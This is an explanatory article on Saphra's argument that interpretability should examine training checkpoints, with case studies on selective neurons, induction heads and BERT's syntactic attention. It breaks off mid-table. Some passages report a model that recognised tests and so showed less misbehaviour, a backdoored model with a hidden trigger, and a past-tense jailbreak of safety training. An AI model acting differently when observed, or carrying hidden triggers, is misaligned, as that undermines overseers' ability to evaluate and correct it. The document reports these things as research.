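# Naomi Saphra's "Interpretability Creationism": checking explanations of a model against its training

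## The argument of the essay

Interpretability creationism is Naomi Saphra's name for explaining a trained neural network from its final state while ignoring how it developed. Saphra, a machine-learning researcher then at New York University, set out the idea in a 2023 essay, *Interpretability Creationism*, in the online magazine The Gradient. Interpretability researchers look inside neural networks, usually after training has finished, to find out what the networks have learned and why they behave as they do. Saphra argues that explanations based only on the finished model are unreliable, and that researchers should repeat their analyses on versions of the model saved during training.

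### Training, and the tools for looking inside

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes them in small steps. At each step, a program picks a small random batch of examples, measures the network's error on them (the loss), computes which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it slightly that way. In symbols, a weight w becomes w − ηg, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w and η is a small number that sets the step size. A language model goes through a great many of these steps, typically while predicting the next word in a text, and nobody specifies what should form inside it along the way.

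Engineers often save copies of a model's weights as training proceeds. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and the final checkpoint is the finished model. "Training dynamics" refers to how a model's weights, internal structures and behaviour change during training. A structure here means any pattern inside a model that a person can describe, such as an attention head (a component that passes information from some words in a text to others) that tracks grammar.

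Much of the work on finished models relies on probes and ablation. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations contain that information. Ablation means switching off or altering part of a trained model to see how its behaviour changes. The researcher chooses a measure of performance M, runs the model normally, then runs it again with the part's value replaced by zero, by an average, or by the value it took on some other input. The difference, M(normal) − M(altered), is the estimate of how much the part matters.

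### From the cuckoo to the network

Saphra opens with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg honoured the host by giving it a chance to show Christian hospitality, and the host seemed to feed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than its own evicted chicks. Saphra credits Darwin's work with undermining this belief, since the cuckoo is a parasite that tricks its host. Observers had seen a behaviour, assumed that it had a purpose, and invented one. Saphra thinks interpretability researchers do the same when they find a tidy pattern in a model, such as attention that follows grammar or a neuron that responds to only one class of image, and conclude that the model needs it.

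Probes cannot settle whether a model uses the information they find. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field that Saphra co-wrote, list several ways for a probe to succeed on information that plays no part in the model's output. Activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the target, as word frequency does with part of speech. A flexible enough probe can even score well by exploiting noise. Researchers partly guard against this last problem with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones reveals very little about the model. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that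 the information is present.

Saphra acknowledges that she has published probing papers too, but she criticizes them because a feature's presence at the end of training reveals little about a model's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others. She cites work by Lovering and colleagues on finetuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower task. They learned more about the finetuned model's performance from the finetuning data combined with how easily a feature could be extracted at the start of finetuning than from a probe at the end.

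Saphra has two worries about ablation, which seems to solve the problem because it tests what happens when the structure is removed. First, researchers can often make only slight changes to particular units, so they may miss how those units interact with the rest of the model. Second, as she explained in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may not be specific to French. It may have strong connections to everything else, so that removing it harms French among other things.

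Her other worry is that ablation puts a network in unfamiliar conditions. Models can behave erratically on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. An ablated network is in a similar position, since its remaining parts have to work with internal values that never occurred in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. Substituting a value from another real input is a milder change than substituting zero, though the combination of that value and everything around it may still be new. Saphra asks rhetorically why such shifts, if they cause erratic behaviour, wouldn't also produce misleading patterns, but she doesn't measure how often ablation misleads. Her argument justifies caution about a single ablation result but doesn't show that most of them are wrong.

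Ablation can also err in the other direction. When one part of a network is removed, other parts may compensate for it, so an ablation that does no damage does not prove that the structure was idle. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites this effect, called self-repair, as a reason why causal interventions do not give clean information.

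### Four things a structure might be

A structure can be present in a model and describable without doing the job it appears to do. Saphra borrows four possible explanations for why such a structure exists from evolutionary biology.

It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone: it served a purpose earlier in training and no longer does. It may be tied to another structure by dependency, as a complex eye depends on an earlier ability to sense light. It may be a competitor, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell relies less on its eyes and loses visual acuity. Or it may be a side effect, which biologists sometimes call a spandrel, that training produced as a by-product and that never served the behaviour at all. Saphra's comparison for this is junk DNA. (The shorter version of *Interpretability Creationism* on Saphra's own blog leaves out competition.)

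These are often hard to tell apart from the final checkpoint alone. By then the model uses neither a vestigial structure nor a side effect, and only earlier checkpoints could show that it once depended on the vestigial one. A prerequisite may also be unused by then, if it only allowed something else to form. Competition should appear as one structure weakening while another grows, which a single checkpoint cannot show.

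There are reasons to expect such leftovers. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict the next word from the few words just before it. They pick up linguistic patterns only later. A structure that helped with the crude early strategy could easily outlast it. Saphra also mentions the information bottleneck hypothesis, which holds that networks first memorise their inputs and then compress them, keeping only what is relevant to the output. The n-gram claim has since gained support. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite findings that a model's predictions track the frequencies of single words first, then those of word pairs, then triples.

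### Football match

The essay's main example is about grammar. A syntax tree is a diagram of how the words of a sentence group into phrases. Some researchers have found that words close together on the tree have similar representations inside a language model. They have taken this as evidence that the model handles sentences hierarchically, building phrases out of words and larger phrases out of smaller ones.

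In the sentence "My uncle drove me to a football match", "football" and "match" are close together on the syntax tree, while "uncle" and "football" are far apart. If the model represents grammar, the first pair should have similar representations and the second should not. But "football match" is also a very common phrase, and "uncle" rarely appears with "football". A model that had learned only which words occur together would produce the same pattern, so the measurement at the final checkpoint fits both explanations.

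Saphra then notes that language models encode mostly local information early in training, and that they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases. This makes her more confident that some language models are hierarchical. The second observation is stronger evidence than the first, because a model that merely counted co-occurrences would also learn short, frequent phrases first, but counting alone doesn't obviously explain why a familiar phrase should make a longer relation easier to learn. A researcher could also distinguish hierarchy from counting without the training history, by testing the finished model on words that are grammatically close but rarely appear together. The example shows how checkpoints add evidence, but is less convincing as a case where they are necessary.

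### What the essay proposes and concedes

Saphra asks anyone who analyses a trained model to apply the same analysis to several earlier checkpoints, then check whether the pattern changes and whether the explanation still makes sense given what happened early in training. She describes having to do this in her own research, on text classifiers trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights). Public collections of checkpoints, including MultiBERTs and Pythia, make this feasible for language models, and she says it adds very little overhead. That is true where somebody has released the checkpoints, but in the Quanta interview she says that companies rarely release them, even those that give some access to a model's internals.

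She also makes two concessions. The first is that observing training does not establish causes, which takes interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics rather than wait for a natural experiment, and claims based on training dynamics may need the same kind of confirmation. The second is that some claims can be checked without studying training. A finished model is enough to show that a neuron activates in the presence of some property, or that some information remains accessible. Saphra writes that ancient people could tell what many organs were for: eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". She includes the last, mistaken example as a warning that what seems obvious can be wrong.

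In 2025 Saphra told Quanta Magazine that most interpretability researchers want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Someone might find a neuron that activates before a model outputs French, and might even produce more French by turning the neuron up. That is a good answer to how the model works, but it leaves open what in training made the neuron form and whether another model would have one. Saphra thinks these questions matter for predicting what a model will do in future. Training history can also help show how a model works, because a structure responsible for an ability should tend to arise together with it.

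### Objections

Saphra grants in the essay that gradient descent differs from evolution, since it has no population, reproduction or inheritance, only a single set of weights adjusted to reduce the loss. The argument requires only that structures can outlast their use, which gradient descent allows. If a structure has stopped affecting the loss, the slope for its weights is close to zero, so there is little pressure to remove it. It can be removed by a regulariser, a term added to the training objective to encourage or discourage some property, such as a penalty on large weights. Barez and colleagues recount that in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the parts that memorised the training answers disappear once a general method has formed. How much vestigial structure a network carries therefore depends on its training recipe and can't be inferred from the amount of junk in the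 human genome.

A more serious difficulty is that a structure's origin need not determine its present use. Feathers probably did not evolve for flight, but birds now fly with them. A similar change can occur in networks with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B and promotes C as the next item. These heads form in a phase transition, an abrupt change during training. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some of them later turn into heads of another kind, which become mainly responsible for the model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Anyone who labelled those heads by their origin would be wrong about the finished model. One reply is that only a series of checkpoints reveals such a change, and that the series includes the finished model. This saves the proposal but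 limits it, since history suggests what a structure might be for, but the finished model still has to be tested. Saphra's stronger remark to Quanta, that without knowing a model's origins one does not understand why anything in it works, is hard to reconcile with the essay's concession about simple claims.

AI systems have improved enormously through large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after the fact, with little theory of how training produces what it does, so an engineer may see no need for one. Biderman and colleagues accept the success but argue that without predictive theory, developers cannot anticipate failures, and what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. They call the prevailing habit "fix it in post", after the film-makers' practice of leaving problems on set for the editors. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts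 like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which did not remove the underlying bias. Safety training can also fail when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense.

These cases show that patches are brittle, but not that studying training would have produced anything better. One of the paper's historical parallels can also support the opposite view, since the Wright brothers built their aircraft using wind-tunnel tables well before a full theory of flight existed. Scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget, are a better argument for studying training. Laboratories already use them to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

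The last objection is that people responsible for the safety of deployed models need tools today. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read the text may catch less. Barez and colleagues call this general outlook pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing tasks that matter for safety and using whatever works, without waiting for complete understanding.

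When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the measured rate was roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's team, in retelling the case, stresses that the researchers' understanding of the model was highly incomplete but was enough to get this result.

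Biderman and colleagues call the concern legitimate and want the study of training to supplement such safeguards. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Lindsey's reasons for the change include the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and Google DeepMind's team writes in a companion post that training drives most of a model's safety properties. How far the essay's criticism applies also depends on what a tool is for. A monitor that raises an alarm only needs the relevant information to be present, so the criticism of probes hardly applies to it. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers built a model with a hidden harmful behaviour set off by a trigger, and a simple linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly. But investigators who go on to say why a model misbehaved are making the kind of claim Saphra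 distrusts.

### From checking explanations to shaping training

In the 2023 essay, Saphra asks for a check on explanations. Biderman and colleagues want a science of training dynamics and propose to judge its progress by what it enables people to do. Saphra co-wrote both their paper and the survey by Barez and colleagues, so neither is independent support for the essay. Stella Biderman and Fazl Barez also co-wrote both.

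They name three abilities, each harder than the one before. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervention means noticing that a run is heading toward an undesirable result and redirecting it, for example by changing the data before the model memorises sensitive text. Design means choosing the properties in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces them. They treat all three as signs of understanding, not as the goal itself, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

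Prediction also helps with a weakness in the original proposal. An account of how a structure developed can be as much an invention as an account of what it is for, and more checkpoints provide more material for inventing one. A prediction helps because it can turn out to be wrong. Biderman and colleagues recall that in 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted a moth with a tongue to match, which naturalists found more than four decades later. In their nearest equivalent from AI, the researchers behind Pythia predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. They first found that order made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the prediction.

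Biderman and colleagues also answer two views that are more relevant to this larger ambition than to the essay. The first is that networks are too complex or too random for theory. They reply that scaling laws are already a useful partial theory, and that thermodynamics and genetics handle randomness with statistics. The second is that the research should be left to AI systems, whether or not humans can follow the results. They reply that this may produce better models faster without giving us any understanding of how they fail.

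Biderman and colleagues say progress is uneven. Work on memorisation has advanced a fair amount, while fairness researchers still mostly measure bias after training. Designing training to produce a chosen behaviour is the furthest off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in US labour statistics. Setting the share of women in the training data to that proportion does not achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

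## Repeating an analysis across saved checkpoints

When a researcher follows Saphra's advice to repeat an analysis on earlier checkpoints, the result depends on which checkpoints she picks, how she measures the model's behaviour, and whether she can recognise the same structure from one checkpoint to the next.

### What the explanation predicts

Most explanations of a structure imply a prediction about timing, which researchers should write down before looking at any checkpoints. If an attention head is responsible for a model's grammar, it should form before the grammar improves or at the same time. If the head is vestigial, removing it should do more harm at some earlier checkpoint.

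A prediction about when a structure and the behaviour it explains will appear has to allow for a delay between them. Barez and colleagues describe grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and learns to handle new ones only much later. In networks that learn modular arithmetic, the general method develops gradually while accuracy on new examples stays near chance, because the network still relies on its memorised answers. Anyone who expected the method and the accuracy to change at the same training step would wrongly conclude that the method doesn't explain the accuracy.

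Saphra's essay in The Gradient describes text classifiers from her own research that fell into clusters, each handling new data differently. Her team suspected that training runs had become trapped in separate regions, but one cluster might have held slower runs that would eventually join the other. As training continued, trapped models should become more tightly connected to their own cluster, while slow ones should leave it. Across checkpoints, models central to either cluster became more connected to it, although some others moved to the better cluster.

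### Choosing models and checkpoints

The analysis also requires a model whose developers have published its checkpoints. In 2023, Saphra recommended MultiBERTs, a set of models that fill in missing words. For models that predict the next word, Barez and colleagues point to Pythia and OLMo in their 2026 survey. Pythia's training text is also public, so a researcher can check how often a given phrase appears in it.

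The best model to study depends on the question. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studies how grammar develops in three models with about a billion weights each. It uses Pythia for its many early checkpoints, OLMo for its much longer training, and BLOOM for its training on many languages.

The spacing of checkpoints matters because large changes often happen very early in training. One well-known transition, described below, takes place between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) into training. If developers save checkpoints at 20 equal intervals during a run of 300 billion tokens, the first one after the start comes at 15 billion, well after the transition has ended.

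Bayazit and colleagues looked for important moments in training before choosing which checkpoints to analyse in detail. They tracked accuracy on subject–verb agreement and compared the activations in the middle of the network between every pair of checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, so they chose checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, plus a late one at 286 billion. OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to when the model had settled. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions.

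### Measuring the behaviour

Researchers need a measure aimed at the particular behaviour, because accuracy alone can mislead. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent from smaller models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the suddenness came from the metric. If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden jump in accuracy.

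The remedy is to report a continuous score alongside accuracy. For grammatical agreement, Bayazit and colleagues used the difference between the log-probabilities of the wrong and right words after the same opening. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the score would compare "is" with "are". It can improve while the model still prefers the wrong word.

The artefact explanation covers some of the reported cases but not all. Barez and colleagues cite later studies that found sharp changes within single training runs in continuous metrics, the loss on individual examples and internal representations. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, adds that a model's loss during training predicts its abilities better than its size does. This matters because the original dispute was largely about finished models of different sizes, whereas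 checkpoints are saved from one model as it trains.

A jump in accuracy but not in a continuous score is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. A jump in both is better evidence, but doesn't show that any single component changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

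### Untrained baselines and matching features

Researchers should also run the same analysis on the network before training, when its weights are still random. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers usually label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found that sparse autoencoders yield plausible interpretations even of untrained networks. Different words produce different activations in a random network too, so a feature that responds to one word need not be a product of training. If the untrained network gives equally good results, a feature's plausible label is not evidence that training produced the feature, though the feature may still do something in the finished model.

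A probe or sparse autoencoder fitted at one checkpoint works less well at another, because the model may represent the same information differently. Fitting a new probe at each checkpoint shows when the information becomes available, but not whether the model represents it with the same feature throughout.

Bayazit and colleagues dealt with this by using a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for several checkpoints at once. The crosscoder multiplies the activation x_c at each checkpoint c by that checkpoint's own encoding matrix W_c, then combines the results into a shared list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ W_c x_c + b), where b is a constant and ReLU turns negative values into zero. A separate decoding matrix for each checkpoint reconstructs its activations from f. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the use of many features. Feature 500 is then the same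 item in the list at every checkpoint, though its role may be large at one and absent at another.

To measure that role, they estimated how much the agreement score would change if they set the feature to zero, then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints. For a feature that detects plural nouns for people, such as "students", the shares were 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. Detectors of grammatical classes generally replaced detectors of particular word fragments, and new features kept appearing after accuracy levelled off.

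These shares do not measure how large a feature's total effect is, so the team concentrated on the features with the largest effects. The estimates also rely on an approximation, and people have to judge what each feature means. The overhead is larger than Saphra suggested, since a crosscoder for three checkpoints of a one-billion-weight model took roughly 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor. Scoring every neuron or head afresh at each checkpoint avoids matching and often takes less computation, and researchers did this in the two cases that follow.

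### Class-selective neurons

In networks that classify images, some neurons respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to any other. When researchers ablated these neurons in fully trained networks, overall accuracy often barely changed, even though the neurons look like an obvious part of how the network decides.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, pointed out that such ablations cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective neurons at all. They defined a neuron's selectivity as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r is its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They added a regulariser so that training minimised the classification loss minus α times the average selectivity, which means a negative α discourages selectivity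 and a positive α encourages it.

The researchers trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, with 20 random seeds per setting. At α = −1, average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy returned to about its original level at α = −3 and fell steadily beyond −3.5. A smaller network, ResNet20, gained no accuracy on another image set, CIFAR10, but the researchers could cut its selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing any. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tested. They also checked whether the networks had spread the selectivity across groups of neurons, and found that even the most selective combinations had become less selective.

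Networks seemed to learn more selectivity than they needed, and it was unclear why they learned it at all. To find out, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined the training history in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the much larger ImageNet collection for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and measured selectivity after each one. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last layers.

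They also ablated neurons at different epochs. Removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers did more damage early in training than later, although the pattern was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Removing random neurons did more damage even in the early epochs, so the selective neurons were never the most important. The researchers suggest that the selective neurons served as a crude shortcut. Early and late layers had very similar representations at first, so the late layers could have relied on class information from the early ones.

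The timing experiment gives better evidence. Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's regulariser to the early and middle layers at a strength of α = −20. Applying it from the start (epoch 0) significantly reduced accuracy, but waiting until epoch 5 left the network almost as accurate as one trained without it. Starting at epochs 1 to 4 gave results similar to starting at epoch 5, so the damage came from suppressing selectivity during the first epoch.

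This seems to conflict with Biderman and colleagues, who cite Leavitt and Morcos in writing that selective neurons turned out to damage performance. The two experiments used very different strengths of suppression. Leavitt and Morcos found improvement only with mild suppression, and they too found harm when it was strong. In Ranadive and colleagues' experiment, starting at epoch 0 rather than epoch 5 made little difference to accuracy at α = −1, but a gap appeared at −5 and became large at −10 and −20. Mild suppression can remove excess selectivity, while strong suppression from the beginning interferes with something the network needs. The values of α are not strictly comparable, since the teams used different networks and regularised different layers. Biderman and colleagues' statement is also too general, since the improvement appeared in ResNet18 but not in ResNet20 or ResNet-50.

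"Vestigial" reasonably describes the selective neurons in early and middle layers, but not those in the last layers, which the finished network still needs. Some doubt remains even about the early ones, because strongly encouraging selectivity for the first four epochs also harmed the network. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the network normally learns roughly the right amount of selectivity, but a very strong regulariser, whether it encourages or discourages selectivity, might disrupt the start of training for other reasons.

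### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the best-known structure that researchers have followed through training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 language models over the course of training to find out whether these heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to predict what comes later.

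Its in-context learning score is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. Both losses depend on how good the model is in general, so subtracting one from the other isolates the benefit of having more preceding text. The score is negative when the model does better later in the text, so people usually quote its size. The size was below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) before about 2.5 billion tokens of training. It reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model assigns, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability to the correct 500th token as to the correct 50th.

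Induction heads formed in the same window. The researchers found them by giving each checkpoint repeated random sequences and scoring every head on whether it attended to the token that should come next. The total loss curve had only a small bump at this point. Models with a single layer of attention developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as expected, because an induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer.

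The team also examined individual predictions in the opening of *Harry Potter*. During the transition, the model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A habit of continuing earlier sequences explains that mistake, while general improvement would hardly explain it.

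Olsson and colleagues cautioned that they had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, which made a coincidence in timing less surprising. Both changes might also have had a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers. To test the connection, they altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into the current one, which lets an induction head form in a single layer. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

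The mechanism behind in-context learning changed after the transition, even though the in-context learning score stayed constant. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They studied 12 models and measured in-context learning by Olsson and colleagues' difference in loss and by accuracy on new questions after ten worked examples.

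The results depended on the measure. Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy after worked examples. Removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector heads reduced it about as little as removing random heads, at least in models with more than a billion weights. But removing induction heads affected the difference in loss more than removing function vector heads did, in all but the smallest models. Earlier researchers who ablated induction heads and saw accuracy drop had probably also removed some heads that did both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each ablated head's output with its average instead of zero to limit the unfamiliar conditions that ablation creates.

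Yin and Steinhardt found that some induction heads turn into function vector heads during training, and they never saw the reverse change. They speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. The order of events fits that idea but doesn't prove it, since a head might become a function vector head without first being an induction head. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their case was stronger for the moment of the transition than for the end of training.

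### Where the procedure goes wrong

A smooth loss curve can hide many abrupt changes. If a model learns fifty skills suddenly but at different times, its average loss may still fall steadily. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding such changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for.

POLCA breaks down the change in loss by training example and by direction in weight space. For one example and one direction, the change between two checkpoints is roughly the slope of that example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives a curve for each example in each direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

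Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the examples by digit position. POLCA also picked out the skill of carrying a digit, which was hidden in the ordinary curves. The method assumes that a skill corresponds to movement in a fixed direction, which the researchers acknowledge may not always be true. Their formula dates a breakthrough by finding the moment of greatest acceleration in a curve. Every curve has such a moment, so the formula alone cannot show that a curve contains an abrupt change.

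Someone who tracks only one attention head across checkpoints might also report that an ability's mechanism has vanished when another head has taken over. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that a model can keep the same overall algorithm while the parts that carry it out change. It is safer to search the whole model again at each checkpoint and to describe the mechanism by what it does.

Hindsight is harder to guard against, because researchers typically work out a mechanism in the finished model, devise a measure of it, and then apply the measure to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behaviour comes from such retrospective work. If researchers study only runs where an ability appeared, they can't tell how often the structure that preceded it forms without the ability following. To make a forecast, researchers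 must fix the measure and the threshold first, then apply them to a run whose outcome they don't know. Forecasts of behaviour are somewhat further along. According to the survey, Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task and used the results to predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute would acquire the ability. Their method does not depend on identifying an internal structure.

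These analyses require saved checkpoints, which companies rarely release. Yin and Steinhardt studied models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights. In the smallest, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on accuracy when the prompt included worked examples, but the difference between their effects grew with model size. Researchers who lack a large closed model's training history therefore cannot assume that its structures developed, or ended up, as they did in the small open models.

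## Testing a structure by changing how the model is trained

Saved checkpoints alone cannot rule out that a structure and the ability that follows it share a common cause, so researchers can also train the model again while preventing the structure from forming. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, did this with attention that follows grammar in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). The paper addresses the question behind the football-match example in Saphra's essay, which is whether a language model needs the grammatical patterns people find inside it.

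### Grammar in BERT's attention

The team studied BERT, a masked language model. During training, a program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides, whereas a next-word model uses only the words that come before.

In one common way of analysing grammar, every word except the main verb has a parent, the word it attaches to. In the sentence "These patients do respect themselves", "These" attaches to "patients", while "patients", "do" and "themselves" all attach to "respect". In a trained BERT, some attention heads each specialise in one kind of attachment, such as subjects to their verbs or objects to theirs. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure, or SAS.

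They measure SAS with the unlabeled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose grammatical parents the attention heads identify correctly. They compute it on newspaper text with known grammatical links. For each head, they take a word's predicted parent to be the other word with the highest attention weight to or from it. They then use the most accurate head for each type of relation. If these heads identified the parents of "These", "patients" and "do" correctly but linked "themselves" to "patients", the UAS for this sentence would be 3 out of 4, or 0.75.

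UAS measures the model's internals, so the team used BLiMP to test its behaviour separately. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is acceptable English. One pair consists of the example above and "These patients do respect himself". The researchers hide each word in turn and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words. The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, and guessing would score 0.5.

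### Finding when each change begins

To date an abrupt change in a metric f, Chen and colleagues look for the training step t that maximises

[f(t+Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t−Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the rise just after t and the second is the rise just before it, so the formula finds the sharpest upward bend. Here it is applied to invented UAS values, for illustration only, with Δ = 5,000:

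| Step | UAS | Rise before | Rise after | After − before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | | | |
| 15,000 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.27 | **0.25** |
| 25,000 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.22 |
| 30,000 | 0.55 | | | |

The break is at step 20,000, where the rise begins. For a falling curve, the formula has to be applied to −f to find where the fall begins. If the loss stays near 5 until step 20,000, drops to 3 by step 25,000 and then levels off, the sharpest upward bend in f is at step 25,000, where the fall ends.

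Noise can also make the formula give a wrong result, since one unusually low reading creates a bend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) therefore uses the first checkpoint at which the metric passes a set threshold. This is less sensitive to noise, but someone has to choose the threshold.

### What happened in ordinary training

Chen and colleagues trained BERT three times with different random seeds. In every run the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. UAS jumped at the start of this fall, a moment the researchers call the structure onset, and then levelled off. The loss kept dropping, and soon afterwards BLiMP accuracy began to climb sharply, at the moment they call the capabilities onset.

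Between the two onsets, the model's representations became more complex. The main measure was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the representations vary. It declined for most of training but rose during this interval. The team interprets the rise as a burst of memorisation, in line with the information bottleneck hypothesis, although its timing in the middle of training was new. A second measure, based on the gradient of the loss, rose over the same interval. A third, the overall size of the weights, grew throughout training, so the pattern depends partly on how one defines complexity.

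The team checked whether the changes looked abrupt only because of how they were measured. They replaced UAS with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with p/(p + p′), where p and p′ are the probabilities of the acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Both continuous scores still changed sharply. The optimiser might also have been taking larger steps at that point, making ordinary progress look sudden. So the team plotted the results against the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point and the total distance they had travelled. The transitions remained on all three scales.

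The public MultiBERTs runs are compatible with this account but can't confirm the order of events, because both changes seem to occur before the checkpoint at 20,000 steps.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of the two onsets suggests that grammatical ability depends on SAS. There was also a reason for doubt, since UAS and BLiMP scores did not correlate across 25 BERT runs with different seeds. The team therefore added a regulariser to the training objective:

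L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is the usual loss for filling in blanks, and the sum covers every pair of words that an automatic parser marks as grammatically linked. For each pair, γ is the highest attention weight from the first word to the second in any head, plus the highest weight in the other direction. Because γ takes the highest weight anywhere in the network, the regulariser still applies if the pattern moves to another head.

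A positive λ suppresses SAS by penalising attention between linked words, while a negative λ promotes SAS by rewarding it. In a fourth condition, the researchers suppressed SAS for the first 3,000 steps with λ = 0.001 and then set λ to zero. The table gives averages over three seeds, and its loss columns include only the ordinary fill-in-the-blank loss.

| Condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
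|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| SAS promoted | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
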